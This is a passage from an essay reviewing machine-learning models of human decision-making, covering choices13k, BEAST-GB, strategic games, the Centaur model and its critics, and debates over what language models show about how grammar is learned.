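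The researchers repeatedly trained the networks on about 9,000 problems and tested them on the remaining 1,000 or so. One of their measures was preference accuracy, the share of problems in which a model correctly predicts which gamble most people choose.

| Family of theories | What can vary | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | how people value payoffs | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | also how they weigh probabilities | 82.33% |
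| Mixture of theories | which of a few curves people use, depending on both gambles | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | anything | 84.81% |

The curve the network learned for *u* looked much like the ones economists had proposed, but it predicted choices better than any of them. The accuracies in the table differ by at most 3.4 percentage points, but accuracy is a crude measure, since a prediction that 51% of people will choose A counts as correct even if 95% do. The unconstrained network had a clearly lower mean squared error than prospect theory, and 21 other published theories did no better than prospect theory.

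When Peterson and colleagues used about as much data as earlier experiments had provided, the cumulative version of prospect theory predicted choices better than the simple one. With the full dataset, the simple version was slightly better. They think the cumulative version became so popular because of its advantage on small datasets. If they are right, researchers misjudged which theory was better because their datasets were too small to show it.

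To find out what the unconstrained network had learned, the researchers gradually relaxed the theories' assumptions. Letting the value of a payoff depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble improved predictions only slightly, but letting it also depend on the payoffs in the alternative gamble improved them a lot. So how much people value $21 seems to depend on what else they could have won. The researchers also looked for the problems where the network most outperformed classic theories. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes using a network this way, as a benchmark that shows where a readable theory could improve, and calls one version of this method scientific regret minimisation.

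The biggest gaps involved pairs in which one gamble was better in every respect, and pairs that set a likely loss against high uncertainty. Peterson and colleagues then built the mixture of theories around these cases. The mixture has two payoff curves, one of which gives losses more weight, and two probability curves, one of which exaggerates small probabilities. It predicts a fixed share of mistakes when one gamble is obviously better. It predicted choices nearly as well as the unconstrained network and needed less data.

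Psychologists can recognise both expected utility and prospect theory in the mixture's curves. The two small networks that set the blend of curves for each problem are harder to interpret, though Peterson and colleagues found that the highest payoff, the lowest payoff and the spread of payoffs mattered most for the payoff curves.

A program can also search for readable formulas directly. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) applied symbolic regression, which tries out combinations of mathematical operations, to choices13k. The search rediscovered expected utility and a form of prospect theory with a preference accuracy of 82.4%, about the same as the network version. The best formula it found was slightly more complicated and depended only on how far one gamble was ahead of the other.

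### Students and online workers

In 2024 another team found that choices13k and the 2015 competition data show different patterns of choice. They used Bourgin and colleagues' method to train a network on the students' choices in the 2015 competition. Its error was 0.53 on new problems from the same experiments (a typical miss of 7 percentage points) and 2.77 on choices13k (17 points). Networks trained on choices13k also did badly on the students' choices, even though they were trained on far more problems. A simpler random forest transferred better.

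Peterson and colleagues couldn't have found this by testing on held-out problems, because the same online workers made the choices in those problems. They also repeated their main analyses on 1,000 new problems with new participants, but those participants were online too. As with the biased surveys that Meng's formula describes, collecting more answers in the same way would not have solved the problem.

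The team found that the two groups differed most when one gamble was clearly better. Suppose gamble A pays $12, $14 or $96 with probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90%, and gamble B pays $12, $90 or $96 with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 85%. A dominates B because it is at least as likely to pay any given amount or more. For most pairs like this, between 84% and 100% of the students chose the better gamble. Online, the range was 62% to 97%.

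The team suspected that the online workers were choosing less carefully than the students, so it added two kinds of noise to the network trained on students. In the best-fitting version, 27.6% of the online workers guess at random, and the rest have the same preferences as the students but follow them less consistently. If the original network predicts that 95% of students will choose a gamble, the noisy version predicts about 76% for online workers. Adding the noise reduced the error on the choices13k training problems from 2.69 to 1.49, closing more than half of the gap between the student network and networks trained on choices13k itself.

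That doesn't prove that more than a quarter of the workers were guessing, because the online experiment also had fewer rounds per problem and different payments. Workers received a bonus of 10% of their winnings from one choice, but no bonus if the result was negative, so they couldn't lose money. The students also weren't obviously the better sample. People in laboratories often fail to follow instructions too, and in one comparison Mechanical Turk workers did better on a test of attention.

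Still, the discovery makes part of the mixture of theories look less general. The mixture's fixed rate of mistakes on obviously better gambles may describe tired or distracted online workers rather than how people evaluate risk. The reversal between the two versions of prospect theory may also be partly due to these workers, since only the simple version can value a dominated gamble more highly than the better one. The team tried a popular automatic method for explaining the differences between its networks, but the results were hard to interpret. They made progress by using dominance, a concept that economists and psychologists had studied for decades.

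### Combining theory and machine learning

In a second competition in 2018, the organisers encouraged entrants to combine psychology with machine learning. They collected the test data only after announcing the competition, so nobody could adjust a model to fit them. All but one of the 20 entries used some theory of behaviour. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) describes the winner, BEAST-GB. The model builds a long series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Its inputs are the gambles, simple comparisons such as the difference in expected value, measures based on BEAST's assumptions, and BEAST's own prediction.

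Plonsky and colleagues report each model's "completeness" on a scale from 0%, for random guessing, to 100%, for a perfect model whose only errors come from testing a limited number of people. BEAST-GB scored 92.6% in the competition, and 82.8% when they retrained it without BEAST's prediction. On the problems that involved only stated risks, replacing BEAST's prediction with cumulative prospect theory's lowered the score from 90% to 67%.

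BEAST-GB also reached a completeness of 96.2% on choices13k. After training on 176 problems, its error was 1.11, slightly below the 1.13 that Peterson and colleagues' unconstrained network achieved after training on about 9,000. Plonsky and colleagues conclude that theory can greatly speed up learning and remains useful even with a large dataset.

Their own figures suggest a more modest role for theory once data are plentiful. With the full training set, BEAST-GB had an error of 0.842. Removing both BEAST's prediction and the measures based on it raised this to 0.915, a small but reliable difference that increases the typical miss from about 9.2 to 9.6 percentage points. Without them, the model was still much more accurate than the unconstrained network, so much of BEAST-GB's advantage must have come from the decision trees or the simple comparisons.

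The models ranked very differently on a third dataset, which combines 15 experiments by various researchers, all using gambles with at most two outcomes. BEAST scored only 36%, while a version of cumulative prospect theory reached 93.8%. BEAST assumes people care a good deal about expected value, but many participants hardly did. BEAST-GB scored 94.8%, partly because BEAST still put the problems in roughly the right order even though its predicted percentages were wrong.

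A competition therefore ranks theories only for a particular set of problems. Someone who relied on a single dataset would discard prospect theory after seeing the 2015 results, or BEAST after seeing this third dataset. BEAST also scored low partly because its designers had fixed its settings using much smaller datasets. Shoshan, Hazan and Plonsky, in *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model*, rewrote BEAST so that a computer could learn its settings from large datasets and psychologists could still interpret them. Plonsky and colleagues report that retraining such a version on choices13k raised its completeness from 65.8% to 88.3%, about the same as the unconstrained network's.

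BEAST-GB also transferred between experiments much better than the networks had. When Plonsky and colleagues trained it on 14 of the 15 experiments and tested it on the remaining one, its average completeness was 85.3%. For problems that appeared in several experiments, its predictions of people's choices had about 10% less error than predictions based on the choices other people made on the same problem in a different experiment.

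Theory may help less when problems are harder to put into numbers. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) tested similar combinations on gambles described in words, and models that used no behavioural theory predicted choices better than models built around BEAST.

### Choices that depend on another person

In a strategic game, a player's payoff depends on what someone else does. Suppose choosing A earns 40 points if the other player picks C but 10 if they pick D, while choosing B earns 20 either way. The other player always earns more from D. Someone who works this out will choose B. B and D together are the Nash equilibrium, because neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. Someone who assumes that the other player is equally likely to pick C or D will expect 25 points from A and choose A.

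Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, collected 93,460 decisions in 2,416 such games. They measured completeness against a neural network, so a model that does as well as the network scores 100%. The Nash equilibrium scored 22%. A model of people who think one step ahead, dislike risk and sometimes make mistakes scored 82%, and the best model with the same settings for every game scored 86%.

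Zhu and colleagues suspected that people make more mistakes in some games than in others. They kept a model in which players reason two steps ahead, but used small networks to set the noise in each game, both in a player's own choices and in the choices the player expects from the opponent. This raised the score to 96%. Letting the number of steps vary as well added only one more percentage point.

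Zhu and colleagues then identified the features of a game that went with noisier choices and combined them into an index of complexity. The features included how many steps of reasoning were needed to find the equilibrium, how difficult the trade-offs were, and how unequal the players' payoffs were. In a new experiment with 500 games and about 1,000 people, participants took longer over games that scored higher on the index (a correlation of 0.23) and felt less sure of their choices (0.24). These correlations are weak, but they suggest that the index captures more than quirks in the original choices, because it was derived from choices alone and still predicted how long new people would think about new games.

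### The process behind the choices

Anderson imagined scientists finding correlations in records of whatever people happened to do. The researchers in these studies generated the gambles and games themselves, mostly at random, and decided who would see which. A model that predicts the results can therefore predict how choices will change if someone changes a payoff, at least within the range the researchers tried. This is a kind of causal knowledge, gained from many small experiments. But changing the payoffs doesn't directly reveal the mental steps between reading about a gamble and choosing it.

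Different mental processes can produce the same choices. If 70% of people choose machine A, perhaps everyone chooses it 70% of the time, or 70% of people always choose it and the rest never do. A model that predicts only the overall share can't distinguish between these two cases. Peterson and colleagues also fitted the mixture of theories to individual participants, and it predicted their choices somewhat better than prospect theory did, with an average error of 0.058 instead of 0.063 (before multiplying by 100). They don't claim to have found the process behind those choices, and they write that people will still need ingenuity to turn the mixture into a theory of how the mind makes them.

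A model can predict choices without using their real cause, as a simulation in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations* (2026) shows. The paper tested networks on simulated choosers whose options became better or worse over time. In one version, the choosers had no built-in tendency to repeat earlier choices. Networks given only the past choices, without the rewards, still predicted the next choice better than chance and better than four simple rules, such as one based on how often the choosers repeated themselves. The past choices helped because past rewards had influenced them. The researchers knew that the networks were missing the rewards because they had written the program that made the choices, but with human participants they would not have known what was missing.

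Psychologists have the same difficulty in deciding between BEAST and prospect theory, which describe very different processes but can each predict well on suitable problems. More data on choices between ordinary gambles may not show which process people use, and a better test might be to hurry them. If people imagine a few outcomes before choosing, as BEAST assumes, then those with less time should imagine fewer, and the model could predict how their choices would change, whereas prospect theory makes no prediction about time pressure.

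## Centaur, a model trained on ten million human choices

Prospect theory and BEAST each deal with one kind of decision, and neither addresses how people learn, plan or explore. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to cover all of these with a single model, Centaur. They say it can predict and simulate what people will do in any experiment that can be described in words.

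### Training on transcripts

Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Llama is a foundation model, a large network, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks.

To adapt it, they assembled Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote out each experiment as text by hand. Each transcript begins with the instructions and then records everything one participant saw and did. In one experiment, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines, and the transcript gives each choice and the points it earned. In others, people try to remember letters, predict the weather from tarot cards or pick the odd one out of three objects.

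Llama could already predict how a transcript like this would continue. Training adjusted the model to give a higher probability to each choice a person had made, using the rest of the text only as context. Binz and colleagues kept Llama's original parameters fixed and trained only some new ones, equal to 0.15% of the total. That is still about 105 million parameters, or ten for every choice in the dataset. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

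A transcript covers a participant's whole session, so when Centaur predicts someone's fiftieth choice, its input includes the first 49. Much of the later criticism concerns this access to earlier choices.

### Scoring the predictions

Binz and colleagues scored each prediction by its negative log-likelihood, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives machine B a probability of 80% and machine C 20%. If the person chooses B, the score is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. If she chooses C, it is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. A model that always gives each machine 50% scores 0.69 either way.

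If she chooses B 80% of the time, the model's average score will be 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61, or 0.50. No model could do better without some clue about when she will choose C. A model that gave B a probability of 99% would average 0.93, which is worse than tossing a coin, because the score heavily penalises confident mistakes.

The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. It scored 0.44 on average (lower is better), compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for a collection of 14 models, most of them designed by psychologists for particular tasks. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice the person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the collection. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. Versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned for reasoning or following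 instructions did no better than the original, so the improvement must have come from training on the human choices.

The comparison was biased in Centaur's favour, though. Each specialised model used the same settings for everybody, while Centaur could pick up an individual's habits from her earlier choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit the specialised models to each individual, and that using the same settings for everybody puts these models at a disadvantage.

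### New stories and new tasks

Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. One was a new version of the two-step task. In the usual version, the participant picks one of two spaceships, each of which normally flies to a particular planet but sometimes to the other. She then picks an alien on that planet, who may have treasure. The new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Another test, Maggie's farm, added a third option to a task with two slot machines. The last tested logical reasoning, which no experiment in Psych-101 covers, with questions based on the Law School Admission Test.

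| Test | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic carpets | the story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Maggie's farm | the number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | the kind of problem | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The scores are comparable within a row but not between rows, because the tasks have different numbers of possible answers. With three options, for example, guessing scores 1.10, so the specialised model did only slightly better than guessing on the Maggie's farm task. The researchers had fitted its settings to the two-machine task and didn't refit them. The result shows that those settings transfer badly, but the model might still describe people's behaviour well if it were fitted to the new task.

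Centaur also predicted choices better than Llama did in five of six further experiments, which included moral dilemmas and economic games. In the sixth, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

A large model may be necessary only for this kind of transfer. Binz and colleagues trained a smaller version, with 8 billion parameters, that performed well on experiments close to its training data but less reliably on unfamiliar ones. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* reports the same pattern in 14 models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters. Size did not limit their predictions on familiar kinds of experiment.

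### Comparisons with brain activity

Binz and colleagues also asked whether training on choices had made Llama's inner workings more like a brain's. They used scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they fitted a formula that predicts the region's activity from the numbers inside Centaur, then tested it on part of the session they had held back. Centaur's numbers predicted the activity better than Llama's, and much better than those from a specialised model. The best predictions were for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, the one participants had used to respond. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that this may simply reflect Centaur's success at predicting choices.

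A second test used brain scans of five people reading 1,000 short sentences. Training on Psych-101 raised the model's correlation with their brain activity by only 0.007, which was barely statistically significant. The researchers mainly wanted to check that the training had not lowered it.

*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that Binz and colleagues overinterpreted these results. Because the method fits a separate formula for each person and brain region, it can show that Centaur contains information useful for predicting brain activity, but not that Centaur and the brain are organised alike. Both must keep track of the same task, and that alone could produce a correlation.

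Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tried to show how easy such correlations are to get. They gave several general-purpose language models an example of activity in 14 brain regions and asked them to generate activity values for each decision in the two-step task. The values from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.93 with real scans, against a peak of about 0.37 for Centaur. But the two numbers measure different things. Some regions are always more active than others during the task, so, as Da Pelo and colleagues admit, a model can get a high correlation across regions by copying the example it was given. Centaur's correlation depends on predicting how activity within a region changes from one moment to the next, which is harder.

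### What the researchers claimed

The phrase "unified theory of cognition" comes from the AI pioneer Allen Newell, who wanted one set of mental mechanisms to explain results from every part of psychology. Binz and colleagues say that a model that predicts behaviour in a wide range of settings is a first step towards such a theory, and that the next step is to "translate this domain-general computational model into a unified theory of human cognition". According to Orr and colleagues, a 2024 draft of the paper claimed that Centaur was the first true unified model of human cognition, and the published version softened the claim.

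Binz was also cautious in The New York Times (2025). He agreed that Centaur did not yet point to a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", and hoped it would serve as a benchmark for new theories. He and his colleagues had already used Centaur to improve a readable model of how people choose between products. His institute was less cautious and titled its announcement *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*.

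### Taking the task away

If Centaur predicts choices by working out how a person would approach the task, it should do badly when it isn't told what the task is. Xie and Zhu tested this in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* and found that Centaur still beat the specialised models when the text described no task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models when it was told the task but not the person's earlier choices. They concluded that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices.

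Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University went further in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025). They made three kinds of changes to the transcripts of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best.

| What Liu and Ding changed | Tasks on which Centaur still beat the specialised models |
|---|---|
| Removed the instructions | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J" | 4 of 4 |
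| Removed everything except the choices themselves | 2 of 4 |

They concluded that Centaur does not really understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Binz and his co-authors had not answered questions about the study by publication.

On every task, Centaur did significantly worse in all three conditions than with the original text. It was therefore using the information that Liu and Ding removed, although they suggest the original text may have helped partly because it resembled the training data.

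The first two conditions also removed less information than they seem to. Without the instructions, the transcript still recorded that the participant pressed C and lost eight points, then pressed B and got none. Most people could tell from a page of this that someone was choosing between options with uncertain rewards. The order to answer "J" is an even stranger test, because the participant's real choices were still in the transcript and showed that she wasn't following it. A psychologist asked to predict her next choice, as Centaur was, would have ignored the order too.

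The third condition produced a result that is harder to explain away. Given only a list of someone's choices, Centaur beat models that psychologists had built specifically for the task on two tasks. A high score on Psych-101 is therefore poor evidence that a model understands what the participants were doing.

### Whether using the order of choices is cheating

Binz and colleagues' paper contains evidence that Centaur's predictions depend heavily on a person's earlier choices. For choices13k, they estimated a noise ceiling, the best score a model could reach given how much people's answers vary. Centaur scored well above it because the estimate treats each choice separately, while Centaur had access to the same person's earlier choices. When the researchers gave it one problem at a time, Centaur only matched the specialised models and reached about half of the ceiling. The same happened in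 an experiment on choosing between smaller rewards now and larger ones later.

Using this information isn't necessarily a flaw. People tend to repeat their choices, and psychologists include this in their own theories. The specialised model of the two-step task, for instance, has a number for how strongly a person sticks with her previous choice. Earlier choices also show what someone is like. A person who has turned down ten risky gambles will probably turn down the eleventh, and psychologists rely on this when they fit a model to that person's choices.

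The danger is that a model can use past choices in place of whatever caused them, as the networks did when they predicted simulated choosers without seeing the rewards. Suppose someone plays two slot machines for 100 rounds, and after round 50 the better machine becomes the worse one. She plays the first machine for 55 rounds, then switches to the other for good. A model with no information about rewards that always gives a 99% probability to her repeating her last choice will average about 0.06. That is nearly a perfect score, but the one choice the model misses is her switch, which the experiment was designed to study.

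### Simulated participants

One way to expose such a model is to let it play by itself. It makes a choice, receives the result, and chooses again, rather than predicting the next choice in a real person's record. The repetition model would switch machines about once in 100 rounds, at a random moment, regardless of what the machines paid.

Binz and colleagues ran Centaur this way in three experiments. In the horizon task, people choose between two slot machines and sometimes try the less familiar one to learn more about it. Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points, against 52.8 for people, and explored about as much as they did. In the two-step task, some people repeat whichever choice was rewarded, while others also consider where each spaceship usually goes. Centaur's simulated players showed the same mixture. In the third experiment, participants tried to predict other players' moves. Centaur,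 like people, predicted the moves of human players much better (64% correct) than those of an artificial player (35%).

Namazova and colleagues got worse results when they ran Centaur on a task in which one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the odds swapped after round 50. Centaur was better than Llama at predicting the next choice in a given record, but when it played by itself it adapted only weakly to the swap. In some runs it kept choosing the same machine to the end. Llama's behaviour looked more like that of an ordinary learner. The records came from a simple learning model rather than from people, so they don't show how well Centaur predicts human choices on this task. Still, people don't normally stay with one machine to the end after its odds have dropped.

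The two teams disagree most directly about the horizon task. Participants sometimes have one free choice left and sometimes six, and people explore more when they have six because they have time to use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not reproduce this effect, or the way people's choices improve over successive rounds. Both findings may be correct, since Binz and colleagues compared total points and a measure of exploration, and players can reach the same total with different choices. If so, Centaur still misses the horizon effect, which is the reason psychologists use the task.

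Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which is not in Psych-101. Participants match cards by colour, shape or number. They have to work out which rule applies, and it later changes without warning. Centaur made many more mistakes than people did. It kept using a rule after feedback that it was wrong, and it also dropped rules that were working. A specialised model with four settings was better than Centaur at both predicting people's choices and imitating them. The prediction test favoured the specialised model, because it had been fitted to about 300 other people doing the same task and Centaur had not been trained on that task. Binz and colleagues' tests had favoured Centaur. However, Centaur is supposed to work on experiments outside its training data.

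This weakens the case for one of the main uses Binz and colleagues proposed for Centaur, trying out experiments on simulated participants before recruiting real ones. Namazova and colleagues don't think a simulator has to explain anything. Their example is AlphaFold, which is useful because its predictions are accurate. But a simulated participant has to behave like a person in experiments that nobody has run yet, and so far Centaur does this unreliably.

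Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found stranger failures. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a reprint of a news story from *Science*, reports that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. Bowers also got it to give reaction times of one millisecond. Psych-101 includes an experiment on remembering digits, so Centaur had human data on this ability but evidently hadn't learned that human memory has a limit. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues argue that nothing in the model corresponds to the most basic constraints on human cognition.

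### Objections that better predictions would not answer

Bowers and colleagues add that even if Centaur passed such tests, it would be unclear what anyone had learned about the mind. Orr and colleagues develop this objection by comparing Centaur with Soar and ACT-R, two long-running attempts at the kind of theory Newell wanted. Each proposes mechanisms for memory, learning and action, and therefore rules out some kinds of behavior. No serious theory allows memories that become easier to recall as time passes, or people who remember long lists better than short ones. Orr and colleagues think a model like Centaur could learn to predict such people as easily as real ones, if someone trained it on their choices.

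This is a strong argument against treating Centaur as a theory. If the same method would fit human beings and impossible creatures equally well, its success with human beings doesn't explain why they are the way they are and not like those creatures. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people better than it predicted an artificial player, but this doesn't answer the argument, because Centaur had been trained on people.

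However, the title *Not Even Wrong* goes too far, because Centaur makes definite predictions, and Namazova and colleagues showed that some of them are wrong. Orr and colleagues suggest, it seems rightly, that if Centaur had predicted no better than chance, its failure would have refuted no theory of the mind. They also praise parts of the project, including the work of putting so many experiments into a common format.

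The participants in the original experiments looked at pictures and pressed keys, often under time pressure, whereas Centaur reads a written description of what happened. Nobody has tested whether people behave the same way when given the written versions.

Da Pelo and colleagues try to measure how far Centaur is from human cognition. They use the term "ascription fallacy" for concluding that a machine works like a person because it produces the same behaviour. They score Centaur on the two-step task from 0 to 1 for three things: whether it has the mechanisms that psychologists attribute to people, how many kinds of ability it covers, and how closely its behaviour matches people's. It gets 0.17 for mechanisms, 0.37 for range and 0.96 for behaviour. Its overall score, in which mechanisms count for half, is 0.42.

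The total is less informative than the gap between 0.17 and 0.96. Da Pelo and colleagues chose the weights, and moderate changes to them can put the total anywhere from 0.32 to 0.51. They also judged Centaur's mechanisms from its general design instead of examining what it had learned. For example, they gave it no credit for working out where each spaceship is likely to go, because it has no explicit built-in way to do this. But a network can learn abilities that nobody built into it. Checking whether Centaur learned this one would require looking inside it, which Binz and colleagues also recommend.

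Da Pelo and colleagues also report that other language models came close to Centaur's score on the two-step task without any training on Psych-101. The best of them, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 0.54 against Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better). But the models had access to a file that listed which aliens would give treasure in the current round, which no participant could have known. Without that information, Llama 4 Maverick's score rose to 0.67 and GPT-5.1's to 0.69, about the same as tossing a coin. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that a model can match Centaur without training on Psych-101.

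Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) returned to the subject in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* with a thought experiment about a demon that can perfectly describe what anyone is doing in any experiment, including the procedure they follow. The demon compares all 12,720 pairs of experiments in Psych-101 and finds that Centaur does the same thing in every experiment. Centaur reads the beginning of a story about a participant and predicts how the story continues. Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur can't be a general model of cognition because it performs only this one task.

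The demon's verdict depends on how abstractly it describes the procedure. A laptop also does the same thing whether it is playing chess or calculating taxes, in that it fetches an instruction, carries it out and fetches the next one, but few people would conclude that it performs only one task. To establish that Centaur lacks generality, Orr and colleagues would need to show that it processes memory and gambling experiments the same way at a more detailed level.

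The demon is right that Centaur reads about experiments rather than taking part in them, which helps explain Bowers's results. A participant who has to repeat 256 digits must hold them in her head, but a reader can look back up the page. A reader asked for a reaction time only has to supply a number, so the answer isn't limited by the time a participant needs to move a finger.

### Successors

In 2025 Binz told The New York Times that he and his colleagues were expanding their collection of experiments fivefold and planned to train Centaur further. *Psych-201*, a collaborative extension of Psych-101, is still unfinished. The researchers also want to add details such as participants' age and personality, and include more people from outside rich Western countries.

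Other researchers have begun to build on Centaur. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) proposes using models like Centaur to study how programmers understand code. It takes Centaur's success on unfamiliar tasks as evidence that the model can apply regularities in behaviour from one task to another. However, Namazova and colleagues' results with the card-sorting test suggest that this transfer has narrow limits.

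*Cross-Centaur* (2026) describes a successor that bears more directly on the dispute about earlier choices. Its designers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, first on Psych-101 and then on Cross-Psych-101, a dataset that records the same people doing different tasks. The model uses a person's choices in the first task and a description of the second to predict what she will do in the second. Her habit of pressing the same key again is much less useful for predicting her choices here, because the options have changed. If a person's gambling record helps the model predict how she will explore a set of slot machines, the record must contain more general information about her, such as her taste for risk.

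## What language models show about learning language from data

In his May 2016 post *AI now*, Hornstein called deep learning and Big Data "dead theories walking" and added, "We will see this very soon." His forecast was badly wrong about engineering. As of late 2026, deep networks trained on huge amounts of text hold long conversations and write working computer programs, and nobody has built anything comparable from linguists' rules.

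Language models improved quickly. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) recall that in 2011 Ilya Sutskever and colleagues praised a network as "surprisingly good" for producing text about "consistent street forests". More recently, critics tested models by asking whether "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts" is grammatical if "glart" can be a noun for an alien or a verb meaning to please someone. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a later reply to their own critics, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) say they weren't sure of the answer, although both study language professionally. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer the critics wanted and added that the answer might change if the verb didn't work like English "please".

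But Hornstein was also making a claim about human minds, and a useful machine doesn't refute that claim. His reason was that deep learning is a modern discovery procedure and so gets the levels of language wrong.

Futrell and Mahowald find a similar argument behind many objections to language models. The argument is that the models can't represent the hidden structure of language because they learn only from strings of words. Futrell and Mahowald reply that children learn from sound waves, and nobody concludes that children can represent only sounds. The same reply works against Hornstein. The layers of a network don't correspond to phonemes, morphemes and phrases, and nothing in the design prevents a network from learning levels that interact.

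Hornstein was closer to the truth about the intellectual ancestry of language models. The linguists who wanted a discovery procedure studied which elements occur next to which, and language models learn from the same kind of evidence. Futrell and Mahowald think a researcher who worked on neural networks in the 1980s could now fairly say "I knew it could work", while a generative linguist could not. But a discovery procedure was supposed to produce a grammar that linguists could read, whereas a trained network produces sentences and probabilities, and linguists still have to find out what grammar, if any, generates them.

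### The keys to the cabinet

Later in 2016, Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg published an early test of what networks learn about grammar. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. The researchers trained networks on sentences from Wikipedia. Those trained to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural were wrong less than 1% of the time, though they did worse when a misleading noun came between the subject and the verb. Networks trained only to predict the next word made many more mistakes, and the researchers concluded that predicting words was not enough to learn the rule.

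That conclusion did not last. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, learned only by predicting the next piece of text. In tests that Futrell and Mahowald report, it gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one in all but a few sentences. People asked to produce the verb in such sentences get it right about 85% of the time. A model that looked only at the previous three words could not do this, because "to the cabinet" does not show that the subject is plural.

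Researchers compare sentences that differ in a single respect because probability alone is a poor guide to grammar. GPT-2 assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" about 64 times the probability of "The ancient crustaceans expired" because the words in the first are more common. Comparing the probabilities of "are" and "is" after the same words removes most of this problem.

### Piantadosi and his critics

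The psychologist Steven Piantadosi drew the boldest conclusion from such successes in a 2023 paper titled "Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language". Chomsky had argued that the sentences children hear are compatible with infinitely many grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the right one. He inferred that they must be born with constraints specific to language, which he called universal grammar. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Piantadosi answered that language models learn grammar without such constraints, and that they are better theories of language than the ones generative linguists have proposed.

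The linguist Roni Katzir replied the same year that language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition. In a later paper, he and Danny Fox argued that the models fail to make two elementary distinctions. A speaker can know a rule and still stumble over a long sentence that obeys it, and a sentence can be correct but very unlikely. A language model assigns each sentence a single probability, which doesn't separate these factors. Futrell and Mahowald answer that human data are mixed too, since memory, word frequency and plausibility all affect people's judgements of sentences. Linguists infer a speaker's knowledge from controlled comparisons, and they can do the same with a model. This answers the worry about evidence, but not Katzir's complaint about theories, because the parts of a network aren't labelled as grammar or memory, as they are in a linguist's theory.

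Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz also replied to Piantadosi, in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023). They objected that children need far less data than language models, and that a scientific theory has to offer an explanation people can interpret. They also argued that nobody can judge whether a model matches human ability without a separate theory of what people can do. Like one of Hornstein's readers, they compared the models to aeroplanes, but their point was that aeroplanes reveal little about how birds fly.

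Futrell and Mahowald take a middle position. They argue that language models do not replace linguistic theory, which they consider the best available account of what speakers know, but do change which theories of learning are plausible. Two critics, Jon Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz, doubt that the article is so moderate. It imagines a theoretical linguist called Norm having lunch with an engineer called Claudette, and they complained that by the end "Norm is on the menu". In *LLMs are not children*, Lidz and Howitt argue that formal theory explains both the character of human languages and the course of children's learning better than the models do. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, considers it self-serving for linguists to judge the models by how well they fit one particular theory.

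Much of this dispute comes from treating three conclusions as one. If a model masters a rule of grammar, then the rule is learnable from the model's data by a learner with the model's biases. It doesn't follow that children learn the rule in the same way, because they may have different biases and data. Nor does it follow that the model explains how anyone learns the rule, since an explanation requires understanding what the model is doing. Piantadosi's argument depends on all three conclusions, but a critic of universal grammar needs only the first, provided that the model learns from roughly what a child hears.

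### A child's supply of words

In 2017 Hornstein was still asking for networks trained on the speech that children hear. Since 2023, many researchers have tried to train them on a similar amount of language in a yearly competition called the BabyLM Challenge. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many. Entrants therefore train their models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. If sentences spoken to children average five words, Hornstein's estimate of three million sentences comes to 15 million words, between the two limits.

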